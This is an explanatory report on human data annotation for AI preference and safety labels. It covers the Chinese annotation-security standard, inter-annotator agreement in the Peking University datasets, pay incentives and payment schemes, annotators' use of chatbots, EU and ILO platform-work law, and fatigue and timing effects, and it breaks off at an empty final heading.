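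Chinese companies seldom send labelling abroad, partly because the government restricts data exports. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) describes one exception, a man called Ken in Nairobi who is up at 3 a.m. watching video clips repeatedly to decide whether they are in slow motion. He doesn't work at a national base or produce preference labels, so reports about workers like him are not evidence about the bases or about preference labelling.

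### What the standard requires

The standard is GB/T 45674-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. However, binding rules from 2023 already require AI companies to write clear labelling guidelines, train their annotators and keep labels accurate and traceable. Following the standard is probably a convenient way for a company to show regulators that it does so.

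The standard's drafters included the national computer emergency response centre, a Beijing police research centre, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and several universities. Their main concerns were stolen or leaked data, deliberate tampering and unsafe model output. This helps explain why the standard covers door access and network security but sets no rules on pay, hours or breaks.

Labels fall into two groups: functional labels, which train a model to do a task, and safety labels, which train it to respond more safely. Both groups can include written demonstrations and preference labels. In a functional example from the standard's annex, a user travelling to Beijing asks for an introduction to the city. The preferred response describes Beijing, while the rejected one advises the user to visit Nanjing instead. In a safety example, a user wants to download pirated software. The preferred response explains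 that this is illegal and suggests legal alternatives, while the rejected one provides download addresses. Annotators would rarely disagree about pairs like these, so the examples give little help with close decisions.

Suppliers must write separate guidelines for each group, and the main checks differ too:

| | Functional labels | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Good and bad examples, and how to recognise risky content | The main safety risks, and how to answer risky prompts |
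| Human check | A sample from every batch | At least one reviewer approves every label |
| Inaccurate content | Label it again | Correct it or label it again |
| When the whole batch is void | The check finds illegal or harmful content | More than 5% of safety labels fail the safety check |
| Recommended minimum | None | 3% of the dataset, and 200 labels for each risk |

Before starting work, annotators must complete training and pass an examination on the law, the guidelines, the software, data security and recognising risks. They must retrain and pass the examination again at regular intervals or after a major change to the guidelines, and anyone who fails loses permission to work, at least temporarily. The examination could catch people who have misunderstood the guidelines, but the standard does not specify a pass mark or how closely the questions should resemble the real task.

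Alongside reviewers and arbitrators, the standard defines executors, who make the labels, and supervisors, who inspect samples of everyone's work. Nobody may be both executor and reviewer on the same task. Suppose two executors compare the responses about the wool carpet, and one chooses the detergent response while the other chooses the bleach response. The arbitrator can pick the detergent response, discard the item or send it back for new labels, and must keep a record of the decision.

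But the supplier does not have to use two executors. If it uses only one, who carelessly clicks on the bleach, nobody will see a disagreement that points to the mistake. The reviewer then has to spot it alone, while looking at an answer a colleague has already given. The standard also does not require suppliers to calculate how often annotators agree. Guidelines must include quality indicators, but the supplier or its client can choose them.

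An assessor judges whether a supplier conforms by reading its records and examining the labels, for example to check that responses are accurate and free of the listed risks. This is a real improvement on the usual supplier certificates. The assessment would be more useful if the standard also set how many labels the assessor must examine and how many functional errors are acceptable.

### Two hundred per risk, or 3%

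The risks come from a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which is available in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It lists 31 of them. For a dataset of 100,000 items, the two recommended minimums are:

31 × 200 = 6,200 safety labels

0.03 × 100,000 = 3,000 safety labels

The first minimum is more than twice the second, so a supplier that wants to meet both needs 6,200 safety labels, or 6.2% of the dataset. Stopping at 3% would give an average of only 97 labels per risk. The two minimums are equal at about 207,000 items (6,200 / 0.03), and for larger datasets the 3% rule requires more labels.

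The real number could be lower if one item can count towards several risks. For example, a response that insults someone because of their age and region might count as two kinds of discrimination. If every item covered two risks, 3,100 would be enough. The standard does not specify how to count such items.

Now suppose the 6,200 labels form a single batch. The supplier must discard it if more than 310 labels (5%) fail. But there may be only 200 labels for each risk, so every label on medical privacy, for example, could fail and the overall failure rate would still be only 3.2%. The supplier would have to correct any failures it found, but it could keep the rest of the batch, and if it checked only a small sample, it might miss the failures. A buyer should therefore ask for the failure rate for each risk.

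Large datasets can also cover the risks unevenly. For a dataset of a million items, the 3% rule requires 30,000 safety labels. A supplier could meet both minimums by collecting 200 labels for each of 30 risks and the other 24,000 for the 31st, perhaps because those prompts were easy to write.

### How often Chinese annotators agree

The official figures don't cover agreement between annotators, but researchers at Peking University have published some figures on it. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with about 70 full-time annotators from a professional annotation company, all with a college education and good English. The annotators worked eight hours a day on weekdays and earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, compared with Beijing's minimum wage of $3.55. These conditions are far better than those in the inland centres.

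The annotators first decided whether each question-answer pair was safe in 14 categories of harm. Then they ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A quality-control department checked their work and stayed in regular contact with the researchers. In the larger version of the dataset, each pair received an average of 3.34 annotations from different people.

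Annotators agreed on 81.7% of the safety labels, 62.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of the harmlessness comparisons. Since 55% of the items were unsafe, annotators guessing in those proportions would agree on safety about 51% of the time. The chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is therefore roughly 0.63 for safety, compared with only about 0.25 for helpfulness.

The harmlessness figure may even overstate how often annotators' own judgements agreed. Annotators saw the safety labels before ranking and had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. If they all saw the same labels, they had to rank each pair of one safe and one unsafe answer the same way, so they must have agreed on fewer than 61% of the other pairs.

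Agreement had been lower at first. For two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and the researchers had to discard a large part of the rankings. Annotators disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer was harmful, and about how an assistant should discuss subjects like gun control. After the researchers split the task into two stages and introduced the 14 categories, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. By then the annotators also had two weeks of practice, so the new design may not explain all of the increase. Still, as far as the paper shows, the improvement came from changing the task, not the workforce or its pay.

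Ji and colleagues also had the team rank answers on helpfulness and harmlessness combined. They trained one model on these rankings and another on the separate rankings, then had GPT-4 compare each with the original model. The model trained on separate rankings won 86% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, while the model trained on combined rankings won 65% and 69%. The two models also differed in training method, so the labels account for at most part of this gap.

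Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) combined the work of more than 28 annotators with AI labelling for a later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, and report that this made the labels significantly more consistent. This is useful if the AI catches annotators' mistakes. But people who see the same AI suggestion may agree because they all accepted it, so their agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between people who worked alone.

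### What arbitration does to the labels

The BeaverTails figures make it possible to estimate how much work an arbitrator would have under GB/T 45674. Suppose three executors choose the better of two responses, without ties. They either all agree or split two to one. A unanimous vote contains three agreeing pairs of people out of three, and a split contains one out of three. If u is the share of unanimous votes, then

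average agreement between two people = u + (1 − u) / 3

Setting this equal to 0.624, the figure for helpfulness, gives u = 0.44. The executors would disagree on the other 56% of comparisons, and the arbitrator would decide those.

Each comparison then has only one answer, so a reward model trained on these final labels receives the same signal from a two-to-one split as from a unanimous vote, whether the minority made a mistake or had a different opinion. The arbitrator can also discard close comparisons, which may leave the dataset with a larger share of easy cases than the annotators saw.

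Arbitration can also introduce systematic error in place of random error, much of which a majority vote would remove. An arbitrator who settled every dispute and liked long answers could favour them in over half of the dataset. Suppliers can limit this by using several arbitrators and comparing their decisions on the same items, although the standard does not require it.

A good arbitrator can still be better than a vote, because two hurried annotators may both miss that bleach ruins wool, and someone with more time or knowledge can overrule them. The standard also requires suppliers to keep records of arbitration and the original version of any label they correct, with the names and times. A buyer who wants to know where annotators disagreed could ask for these records as well as the final labels.

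### Who decides what is safe

Safety labels depend on the list of risks even more than on the annotators. The first group of risks in GB/T 45654 is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism, violence and pornography. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations and the rights of individuals. The last group covers inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine, which is why the annex to GB/T 45674 treats instructions for building a perpetual motion machine as a safety failure.

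An annotator who follows this list correctly might reject an accurate answer because it harms the national image, while an annotator using another country's list might prefer that answer for its accuracy. Both sets of labels could be reliable, but each would be valid only for its own definition of safety.

The Peking University datasets, which predate the standard, also reflect local choices. The BeaverTails guidelines put encouraging users to join demonstrations in the same category as arson and street shootings, and they count strong personal opinions about political figures as unsafe. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. The 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF include endangering national security and disrupting public order.

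Labels for ordinary harms also depend on definitions. *CourtGuard* (2026) examines why some PKU-SafeRLHF labels change when the responses are judged by a rubric based on the work of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Most of the changes involved borderline responses, which presented facts neutrally but could still help someone cause harm. Overlapping categories made the problem worse. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime in the same dataset, and noted that their annotators did not always apply the categories consistently.

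Under the Chinese standard GB/T 45654, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or designed to produce illegal or harmful content. Developers have to test it on at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs and history. A supplier whose safety labels taught a model to avoid every political question would cause it to fail this part of the assessment. BeaverTails annotators received similar advice that a flat refusal can be safe, but an answer that also offers facts and guidance ranks higher.

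It makes sense for a developer outside China to sort the labels by risk before using them. Labels about violence or privacy may need only a spot check against the developer's own guidelines, while those about the national image would need relabelling or removal. The supplier has to track which risk each label covers in order to count to 200 for each risk, so the developer can ask for that information with the data.

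## Setting pay, contracts and incentives

A developer pays its supplier for labels, and the supplier decides how to pay the annotators. It can pay by the hour or by the item, add bonuses, and refuse to pay for labels that a reviewer rejects. These rules affect the data because they determine which working habits earn the most money.

| Payment rule | What raises an annotator's income | Likely effect on the labels |
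|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | More paid hours | No reason to rush, but no direct reward for care |
| Piece rate | More items per hour | Snap choices, especially on long or difficult items |
| Accuracy bonus | Matching known answers | Care, up to the level that earns the bonus |
| Majority bonus | Matching other annotators | Guesses about what others will choose |
| Unpaid rejection | Labels that reviewers accept | Care, or safe and conventional choices |
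| Loss of access | Keeping the account open | As for rejection, but with far more money at stake |

Suppliers often combine these rules. An hourly wage with a quota of 30 comparisons an hour works much like a piece rate, because an annotator who keeps missing the quota may lose the job.

Platforms sometimes cut off workers who have done nothing wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The article is mainly about drivers and couriers, so the figures may not apply to annotators.

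### When careful work pays

Suppose an annotator earns $0.50 per comparison. Reading both responses properly takes two minutes, so careful work brings in 30 × $0.50 = $15 an hour. Skimming takes one minute and brings in $30. If the platform refuses to pay for the careless labels it catches, and q is the share it catches, an hour of skimming earns

60 × $0.50 × (1 − q) = $30 × (1 − q)

This equals $15 when q is 0.5. Care pays only if checks catch more than half of all careless labels.

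Careless labels are hard to catch by checking. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a theoretical paper on paying preference annotators, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a careless label as a coin toss, which picks the better of two responses half the time. A reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell a lucky guess from a real judgement. Even a platform that checked every label against a perfect answer key would therefore catch only half of the careless ones, and annotators who skimmed would earn the same as those who took care. If the platform checked one label in ten, it would catch 5% of the careless ones, and an annotator who skimmed would still earn $28.50 an hour.

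A larger penalty can make up for rare checks. If each bad label that is caught costs the annotator D dollars in total, skimming earns 60 × (0.50 − qD) dollars an hour. When q is 0.05, careful work earns more than skimming only if D is above $5, the pay for ten comparisons.

A penalty this large would also hurt careful annotators, whose honest judgements sometimes differ from the answer key. Suppose that happens on 20% of comparisons. With one label in ten checked, the penalty falls on 2% of careful labels and 5% of careless ones. The two ways of working earn the same when

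30 × (0.50 − 0.02D) = 60 × (0.50 − 0.05D)

which gives D = $6.25. Both then earn $11.25 an hour, so the careful annotator has lost a quarter of the original $15 to a system meant to stop other people from skimming.

Clearer test items reduce this loss. If careful annotators miss only 2% of the checked items, a penalty of about $5.10 is enough, and they keep about $14.70 an hour. This is a good reason to check annotators with gold questions (items with a known answer) that are unambiguous, and to avoid penalising anyone over close calls.

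Losing an account is the largest penalty most platforms can impose, but how well it deters careless work depends on how much the annotator expects to earn from the account later. Annotators who expect to lose their accounts whatever they do plausibly have less reason to work carefully. In Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, Mophat Okinyi describes how the platform Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Okinyi's report covers the effect of the closure on workers and does not measure the quality of their labels.

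### Experiments on pay and quality

Researchers began testing the effects of pay on crd platforms well before RLHF. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid MTurk workers different amounts, up to ten cents a set, to put traffic-camera images in order. Higher pay led people to do more sets but not to do them better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than the others. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, workers paid for completing a quota did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate.

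In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues studied when bonuses for good work improve quality. Bonuses helped on tasks like proofreading, where looking harder turns up more mistakes, but not on tasks where extra effort made little difference. The exact score needed to earn the bonus mattered little, but the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice. The experiments also suggested that MTurk workers already treat ordinary pay as partly conditional on quality, because they expect very poor work to be rejected.

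Preference labelling probably includes some tasks where more effort improves the labels and others where it makes little difference. An annotator who takes time to look up how to clean wool will notice that a response is wrong to recommend bleach, so a bonus might well help there. More time will do little to settle which of two equally sound poems is better. The surgical-image study also found that paying more for review did not improve the outlines, while Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) found that both a bonus and clearer rules improved annotators' performance.

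Recent work on preference annotators is mostly mathematical. Liu, Wang and colleagues first estimated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from a less careful one. Even on optimistic assumptions, three of four public preference datasets required 100 to 500 labels per annotator, because most of the comparisons were close. The fourth, with mostly clear-cut comparisons, required far fewer. They point out that if each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean inspecting a few hundred labels per person. A company that could afford this could hire the experts as annotators instead.

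They then compared two contracts. A pass-or-fail contract pays the annotator a bonus for scoring above a set mark, while a linear contract raises pay steadily with the measured score. Under both, the company incurs a loss because it cannot observe care directly, but the loss shrinks as it checks more labels. If the company checks n labels, the loss is proportional to 1/√(n log n) under the pass-or-fail contract and to 1/n under the linear contract, which is the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Going from 100 checked labels to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% under the pass-or-fail contract and by 75% under the linear one.

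The difference comes from how annotators respond to a pass mark. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, explain that an annotator whose work is well above the mark can put in less effort and still almost certainly get the bonus. More checks make the score more predictable, so the annotator can safely let quality fall closer to the mark. Companies that want to keep a simple bonus therefore have to set the mark near the quality they need.

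These results assume that annotators know how much effort each score takes and calculate what the score is worth to them. Real annotators may take pride in the work, misjudge their own accuracy or never learn how the bonus works.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some got gold questions that looked like ordinary comparisons, chosen because a reward model was very confident about the answer. Others got questions containing an explicit instruction, such as "select the first option". The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining items between annotators who answered every gold question correctly and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the realistic questions, so these were better at identifying careful annotators. Everyone worked under the same kind of incentive, so the experiment does not show whether a bonus makes annotators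 more careful.

None of these studies varied annotators' pay for preference labels and then trained a reward model on those labels, so the claim that better pay produces better reward models is still an inference from other tasks.

### Paying annotators to agree

Known answers are expensive to produce, so a supplier may instead pay a bonus when an annotator's answer matches those of other annotators. This works reasonably well when everyone is looking for the same fact, but less well for preferences, because a careful annotator can honestly hold a minority view.

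If 70% of careful annotators prefer a short answer to a medical question and 30% prefer a longer one that explains the risks, a ten-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen annotator gives the minority a reason to misreport their preference. Someone who prefers the longer answer can expect three cents for choosing it and seven for choosing the shorter one. Annotators who notice this will report the majority view, and the final labels may show near-total agreement on a question that divides people 70 to 30. A developer could mistake this agreement for high reliability.

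Comparing annotators with an expert can cause the same problem. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, the chance of agreement on one comparison is

½ + 2η(p − ½)(e − ½)

Here η is the probability that the annotator is paying attention, p is the probability that an attentive annotator prefers response A, and e is the probability that the expert prefers A. If p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 32% of the time, while one who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time, so taking more care lowers the annotator's score on comparisons like this one.

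Economists have designed payment schemes that try to make honesty the best strategy even when nobody knows the right answer. The scheme in Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) rewards two annotators for agreeing on the same item and subtracts their agreement on unrelated items. Suppose honest annotators agree on 70% of shared comparisons and, by coincidence, on 50% of unrelated ones. Each earns an average of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points. Two people who always click on the first response agree every time on both, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0, and two who toss coins also earn nothing on average.

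The scheme assumes that annotators judge items independently and that people who see the same item tend to agree. Neither assumption is safe in preference labelling. If two annotators always choose the longer response, and that response appears first half the time, they agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones. They earn 0.5 points, more than twice as much as the honest pair, for applying a bias that the buyer wants to avoid. An annotator whose honest views match a partner's only 30% of the time would lose 0.2 points per item and would score higher by reporting the opposite.

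Another scheme, the Bayesian truth serum that Prelec proposed in 2004, gives minority views a better chance of being rewarded. Annotators give their own answer and predict how many others will choose each option. They gain points if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% choose the longer reply but the typical prediction was 20%, those annotators gain ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 points. The 70% who choose the shorter reply lose about 0.13 points, because the typical prediction for it was 80%.

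The mathematics requires a large group whose members start from the same expectations and treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. With three to five annotators per comparison, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, the percentages would be too rough to be very useful. The supplier also has to pay for the time annotators spend on the extra prediction.

Still, asking about other people's answers may help for simpler reasons. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen tested a range of social and financial incentives on crowd workers analysing content. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would respond and some of their pay depended on it. Most of the other incentives had weak effects. Few workers probably worked out the formulas, so the improvement may have come from thinking about the question from another angle.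 That would help with content that has a correct answer, but on a question of taste it could also draw people towards the majority.

### What annotators report about pay and contracts

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and in-depth interviews with 15. A union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors conducted the research with the advocacy group TechEquity. Respondents reported a median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance.

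Unpaid time reduces the real hourly rate. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. A worker with the median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour. Such a worker has a strong reason to take any task that appears, even one they do not understand. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. The researchers also list unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics as problems.

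Unclear metrics undermine even a well-designed bonus. In the economic models, annotators take more care because they know that care raises their score. If they cannot tell what raises it, the bonus seems more random and gives them less reason to take care.

Outside the United States, most of the evidence is testimony. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany studied their own workplaces with colleagues. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, from the Latin American group, describes irregular hours and unpaid time. Alexis Chávez examines MTurk's practice of paying some workers in Amazon gift cards, which made them more dependent on the platform. Yasser Yousef Alrayes, a Syrian student, made a short film about inadequate training.

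Workers in Kenya have formed the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay and benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that these workers often earn just a few dollars a day and that opaque algorithms largely manage them. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, holds the large technology companies responsible for contract terms.

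This material is good evidence that certain practices exist and of how workers experience them, but weaker evidence of how common they are. Unions and campaign groups tend to reach people who already know them, and workers with a grievance may be more willing to respond. A larger sample recruited in the same way would not correct this bias. Strict non-disclosure agreements also make it harder for outsiders to find a representative sample or check what workers report.

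These surveys also cannot show that the labels were worse. The US report concludes that workers' lack of control over their work leads to lower output and riskier AI systems, but its figures describe workers' experiences and opinions. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to different conditions, for example paid or unpaid waiting time, give them all the same comparisons to label, and check their labels against expert answers.

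Some workers blame other workers as well as employers. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the platform Outlier and was surprised by how many people tried to cheat and then complained about losing access and pay. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but a supplier that sees only rejected labels cannot easily tell a worker who cheated from one who received bad instructions.

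### When annotators paste in AI answers

An annotator who pastes tasks into a chatbot responds to the same incentives as one who skims, but is much less likely to get caught. In the earlier example, careful work took two minutes per comparison. Suppose a chatbot cuts this to 30 seconds and matches the answer key as often as a careful annotator does. Both then fail checks equally often, so the annotator using the chatbot earns four times as much an hour, whatever the size of the penalty.

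The best-known estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they asked 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text to estimate that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one when the instructions did not mention AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making it less convenient to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

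Self-reports give a similar figure. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), 34% of participants surveyed on an online platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

About a third is therefore a reasonable estimate for short writing tasks on open crowd platforms in the first years after ChatGPT. It could easily be higher now that the models are much better and over a billion people use them. The estimate is much less certain for preference labels. Clicking on one of two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so a chatbot saves annotators less work, but a click also leaves no text for a detector to examine. Some projects require annotators to explain their choices in writing, which might discourage careless choices but also give annotators a new reason to use a chatbot.

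Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-assisted answers were of high quality but more alike, and that summaries left out more of the essential information when workers had been asked to avoid AI. But AI use harms a preference dataset because the buyer no longer knows whose preferences it contains. Annotators who consult the same model will also tend to agree with one another and share its biases, and the buyer pays human rates for labels it could generate far more cheaply.

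A flat ban on chatbots will not remove the incentive to use them. Paying annotators for the time careful reading takes would reduce the gain from finishing early, although an annotator paid by the hour could still use a chatbot and spend the rest of the time on something else.

### What the law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms that organise paid work and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The directive includes online work, so it can apply to an annotation marketplace wherever the company is based. But the annotator must be working in the EU, so a person in Nairobi who labels data for a European developer gets no rights under it.

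The EU Platform Work Directive requires national law to presume that a person is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive sets no rate of pay, but employees can claim the minimum wage and other protections under national law, so a piece rate below the minimum would become a legal problem for the supplier.

Several rules on rejection and loss of access also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. Platforms must disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and the grounds for refusing payment or closing an account. They must give written reasons when they do either, and a human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. Workers can also take their ratings to another platform. These rules should make wrongful rejections easier to challenge, which would reduce the harm strict checks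 do to careful annotators.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is among the countries tagged in a Hungarian news report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act swiftly (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). A directive binds governments, so annotators in the other 23 countries will mostly have to wait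 for national laws before they can use these rights against a platform.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193, a treaty on platform work, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling among the types of online work covered. The convention requires safeguards and a way to review automated decisions such as account closures, and it applies to platform workers whatever their employment status. It binds a country only after that country ratifies it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and those of India and the United Kingdom were among 14 that abstained, according to Bot Populi, a site about digital policy.

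The new convention entitles all platform workers to receive what they have earned in full and on time. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe, the legal director of an international transport union, notes that only employees get a right to the minimum wage, although governments must consider extending it to the self-employed. Subasinghe argues that older ILO conventions already entitle employees to pay for time spent at an employer's disposal. The new convention does not directly address waiting time, so a self-employed annotator who spends eight hours a week waiting for tasks could still go unpaid for those hours.

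## Limiting fatigue, time pressure and exposure to distressing material

An annotator who compares one pair of responses a minute makes several hundred judgements in a working day, and some of the material may be violent or abusive. This work can cause four separate problems, which are often all called "fatigue". Tiredness builds up during a shift. Time pressure comes from a deadline, a quota or a piece rate, and can make even the first label of the day less reliable. Habituation occurs when an annotator has read so many threats that an insult seems mild. Lasting distress, such as anxiety or intrusive memories, continues after work.

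Each problem should change the labels in its own way:

| Problem | When it should appear | Predicted change in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Late in a shift, easing after rest | More skipped items, more choices of whichever response comes first, longer runs of the same answer |
| Time pressure | Whenever the quota or deadline applies | Less checking, so more wins for answers that only look good |
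| Habituation | After long exposure, and still present the next morning | A higher threshold for calling something harmful |
| Lasting distress | Over weeks or months, mainly on emotional prompts | A taste for consoling replies |

Fatigue, time pressure and exposure to distressing material may need different remedies. A break helps a tired annotator, but someone who must finish 60 comparisons an hour still has no time to check facts such as whether bleach ruins wool.

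### Tiredness and the order of items

Agreement between annotators can fall a long way during a project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.92 in the first of seven batches and 0.60 in the last. The students, especially two of them, also began to repeat labels more often. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the late batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. But careful labels in the dataset's final proportions, in random order, would produce runs of about 1.6 anyway, so the change is small.

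Tiredness within a session may not explain much of the decline. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, so the students spread the work over more days. The software hid their labels from one another, but students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and discussing it.

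A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline in accuracy. It analysed nine million annotations, mostly short descriptions of images, that MTurk workers had made over several months. Among workers who did at least 100 tasks, accuracy on descriptions fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about images, and rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking them. The busiest 1% of workers writing descriptions worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

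These workers could stop whenever they felt tired, and those whose work was getting worse may have left. Annotators on a fixed shift have less choice about when to stop. The study also tracked each person from first task to last, so averaging could have hidden a drop in quality every afternoon. It is good evidence that months of repetitive work need not ruin labels, but it doesn't show how well people label in the eighth hour of a compulsory shift.

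*Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) examined cases in a long-running series of search-engine evaluations where assessors had judged near-identical documents without noticing. Where they had marked at least one of the two as relevant, they contradicted themselves on 15% to 24% of pairs. Contradictions were more common when the duplicates were further apart. In the largest collection, the documents in contradictory pairs were an average of 213 documents apart, compared with 131 for consistent pairs. The difference was statistically significant in three of the five collections. Tiredness could produce this pattern, but so could forgetting the earlier answer or slowly changing one's idea of what is relevant.

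Annotators' judgments can also depend on the item they saw just before. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that crowd workers scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the sentences in the same order. On two yes-or-no tasks the effect was reversed, and a "yes" made a "yes" on the next item less likely.

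For the better workers, the previous translation's effect on the next rating shrank by about two-thirds between the first and last thirds of a 100-sentence set. Fatigue would be expected to increase the effect. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need practice before they settle on how to use the scale, so ratings at the start of a session have problems too.

### Do fast annotators make worse labels?

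The Setswana students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under nine, but most of the speedup came well before their agreement fell. They also spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

Time limits can even improve quality. Maddalena, Basaldella and De Nart (2016), in *Crowdsourcing relevance assessments*, compared crowd workers' judgements of documents with and without time limits and found that quality was best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) tested limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per document with 60 participants and found no significant loss of quality even at 15, though a study of that size could miss a modest loss. Judging whether a document is on topic is also much easier than checking a long answer or a program, the sort of work that Wen and colleagues gave to time-limited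 evaluators.

Individual accuracy does suffer at extreme speeds. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes a system that shows workers images so quickly that they often press the key too late. Each worker sees the images in a different random order, so the mistakes fall on different images, and an algorithm can combine the key presses to work out which image each worker meant. This method could not correct preference labels from hurried annotators who all choose the tidier answer, because they would make the same mistakes.

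Suppliers often use speed to detect carelessness, and some evidence supports this. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) confirmed an earlier finding that workers who finish unusually fast or unusually slowly tend to be less accurate. In preference tasks, however, a quick choice may only mean that the choice was easy. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on psychological research showing that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and uses response times to improve reward learning. *ResponseRank* also uses response times, but compares them only within groups, such as one annotator's own work, because a naturally fast reader would otherwise appear to have a strong preference in every comparison.

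A steady pace does not prove that an annotator is careful, because someone who skims every item also has a consistent pace. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words, rating them on six scales. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires more than 550 words a minute, over twice a normal reading speed, and leaves no time for the ratings. The researchers kept one very fast annotator, a professional reader, partly because the person's pace stayed consistent and partly, for a better reason, because leaving out those ratings did not reveal an unusual skew.

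### What is known about preference and safety labels

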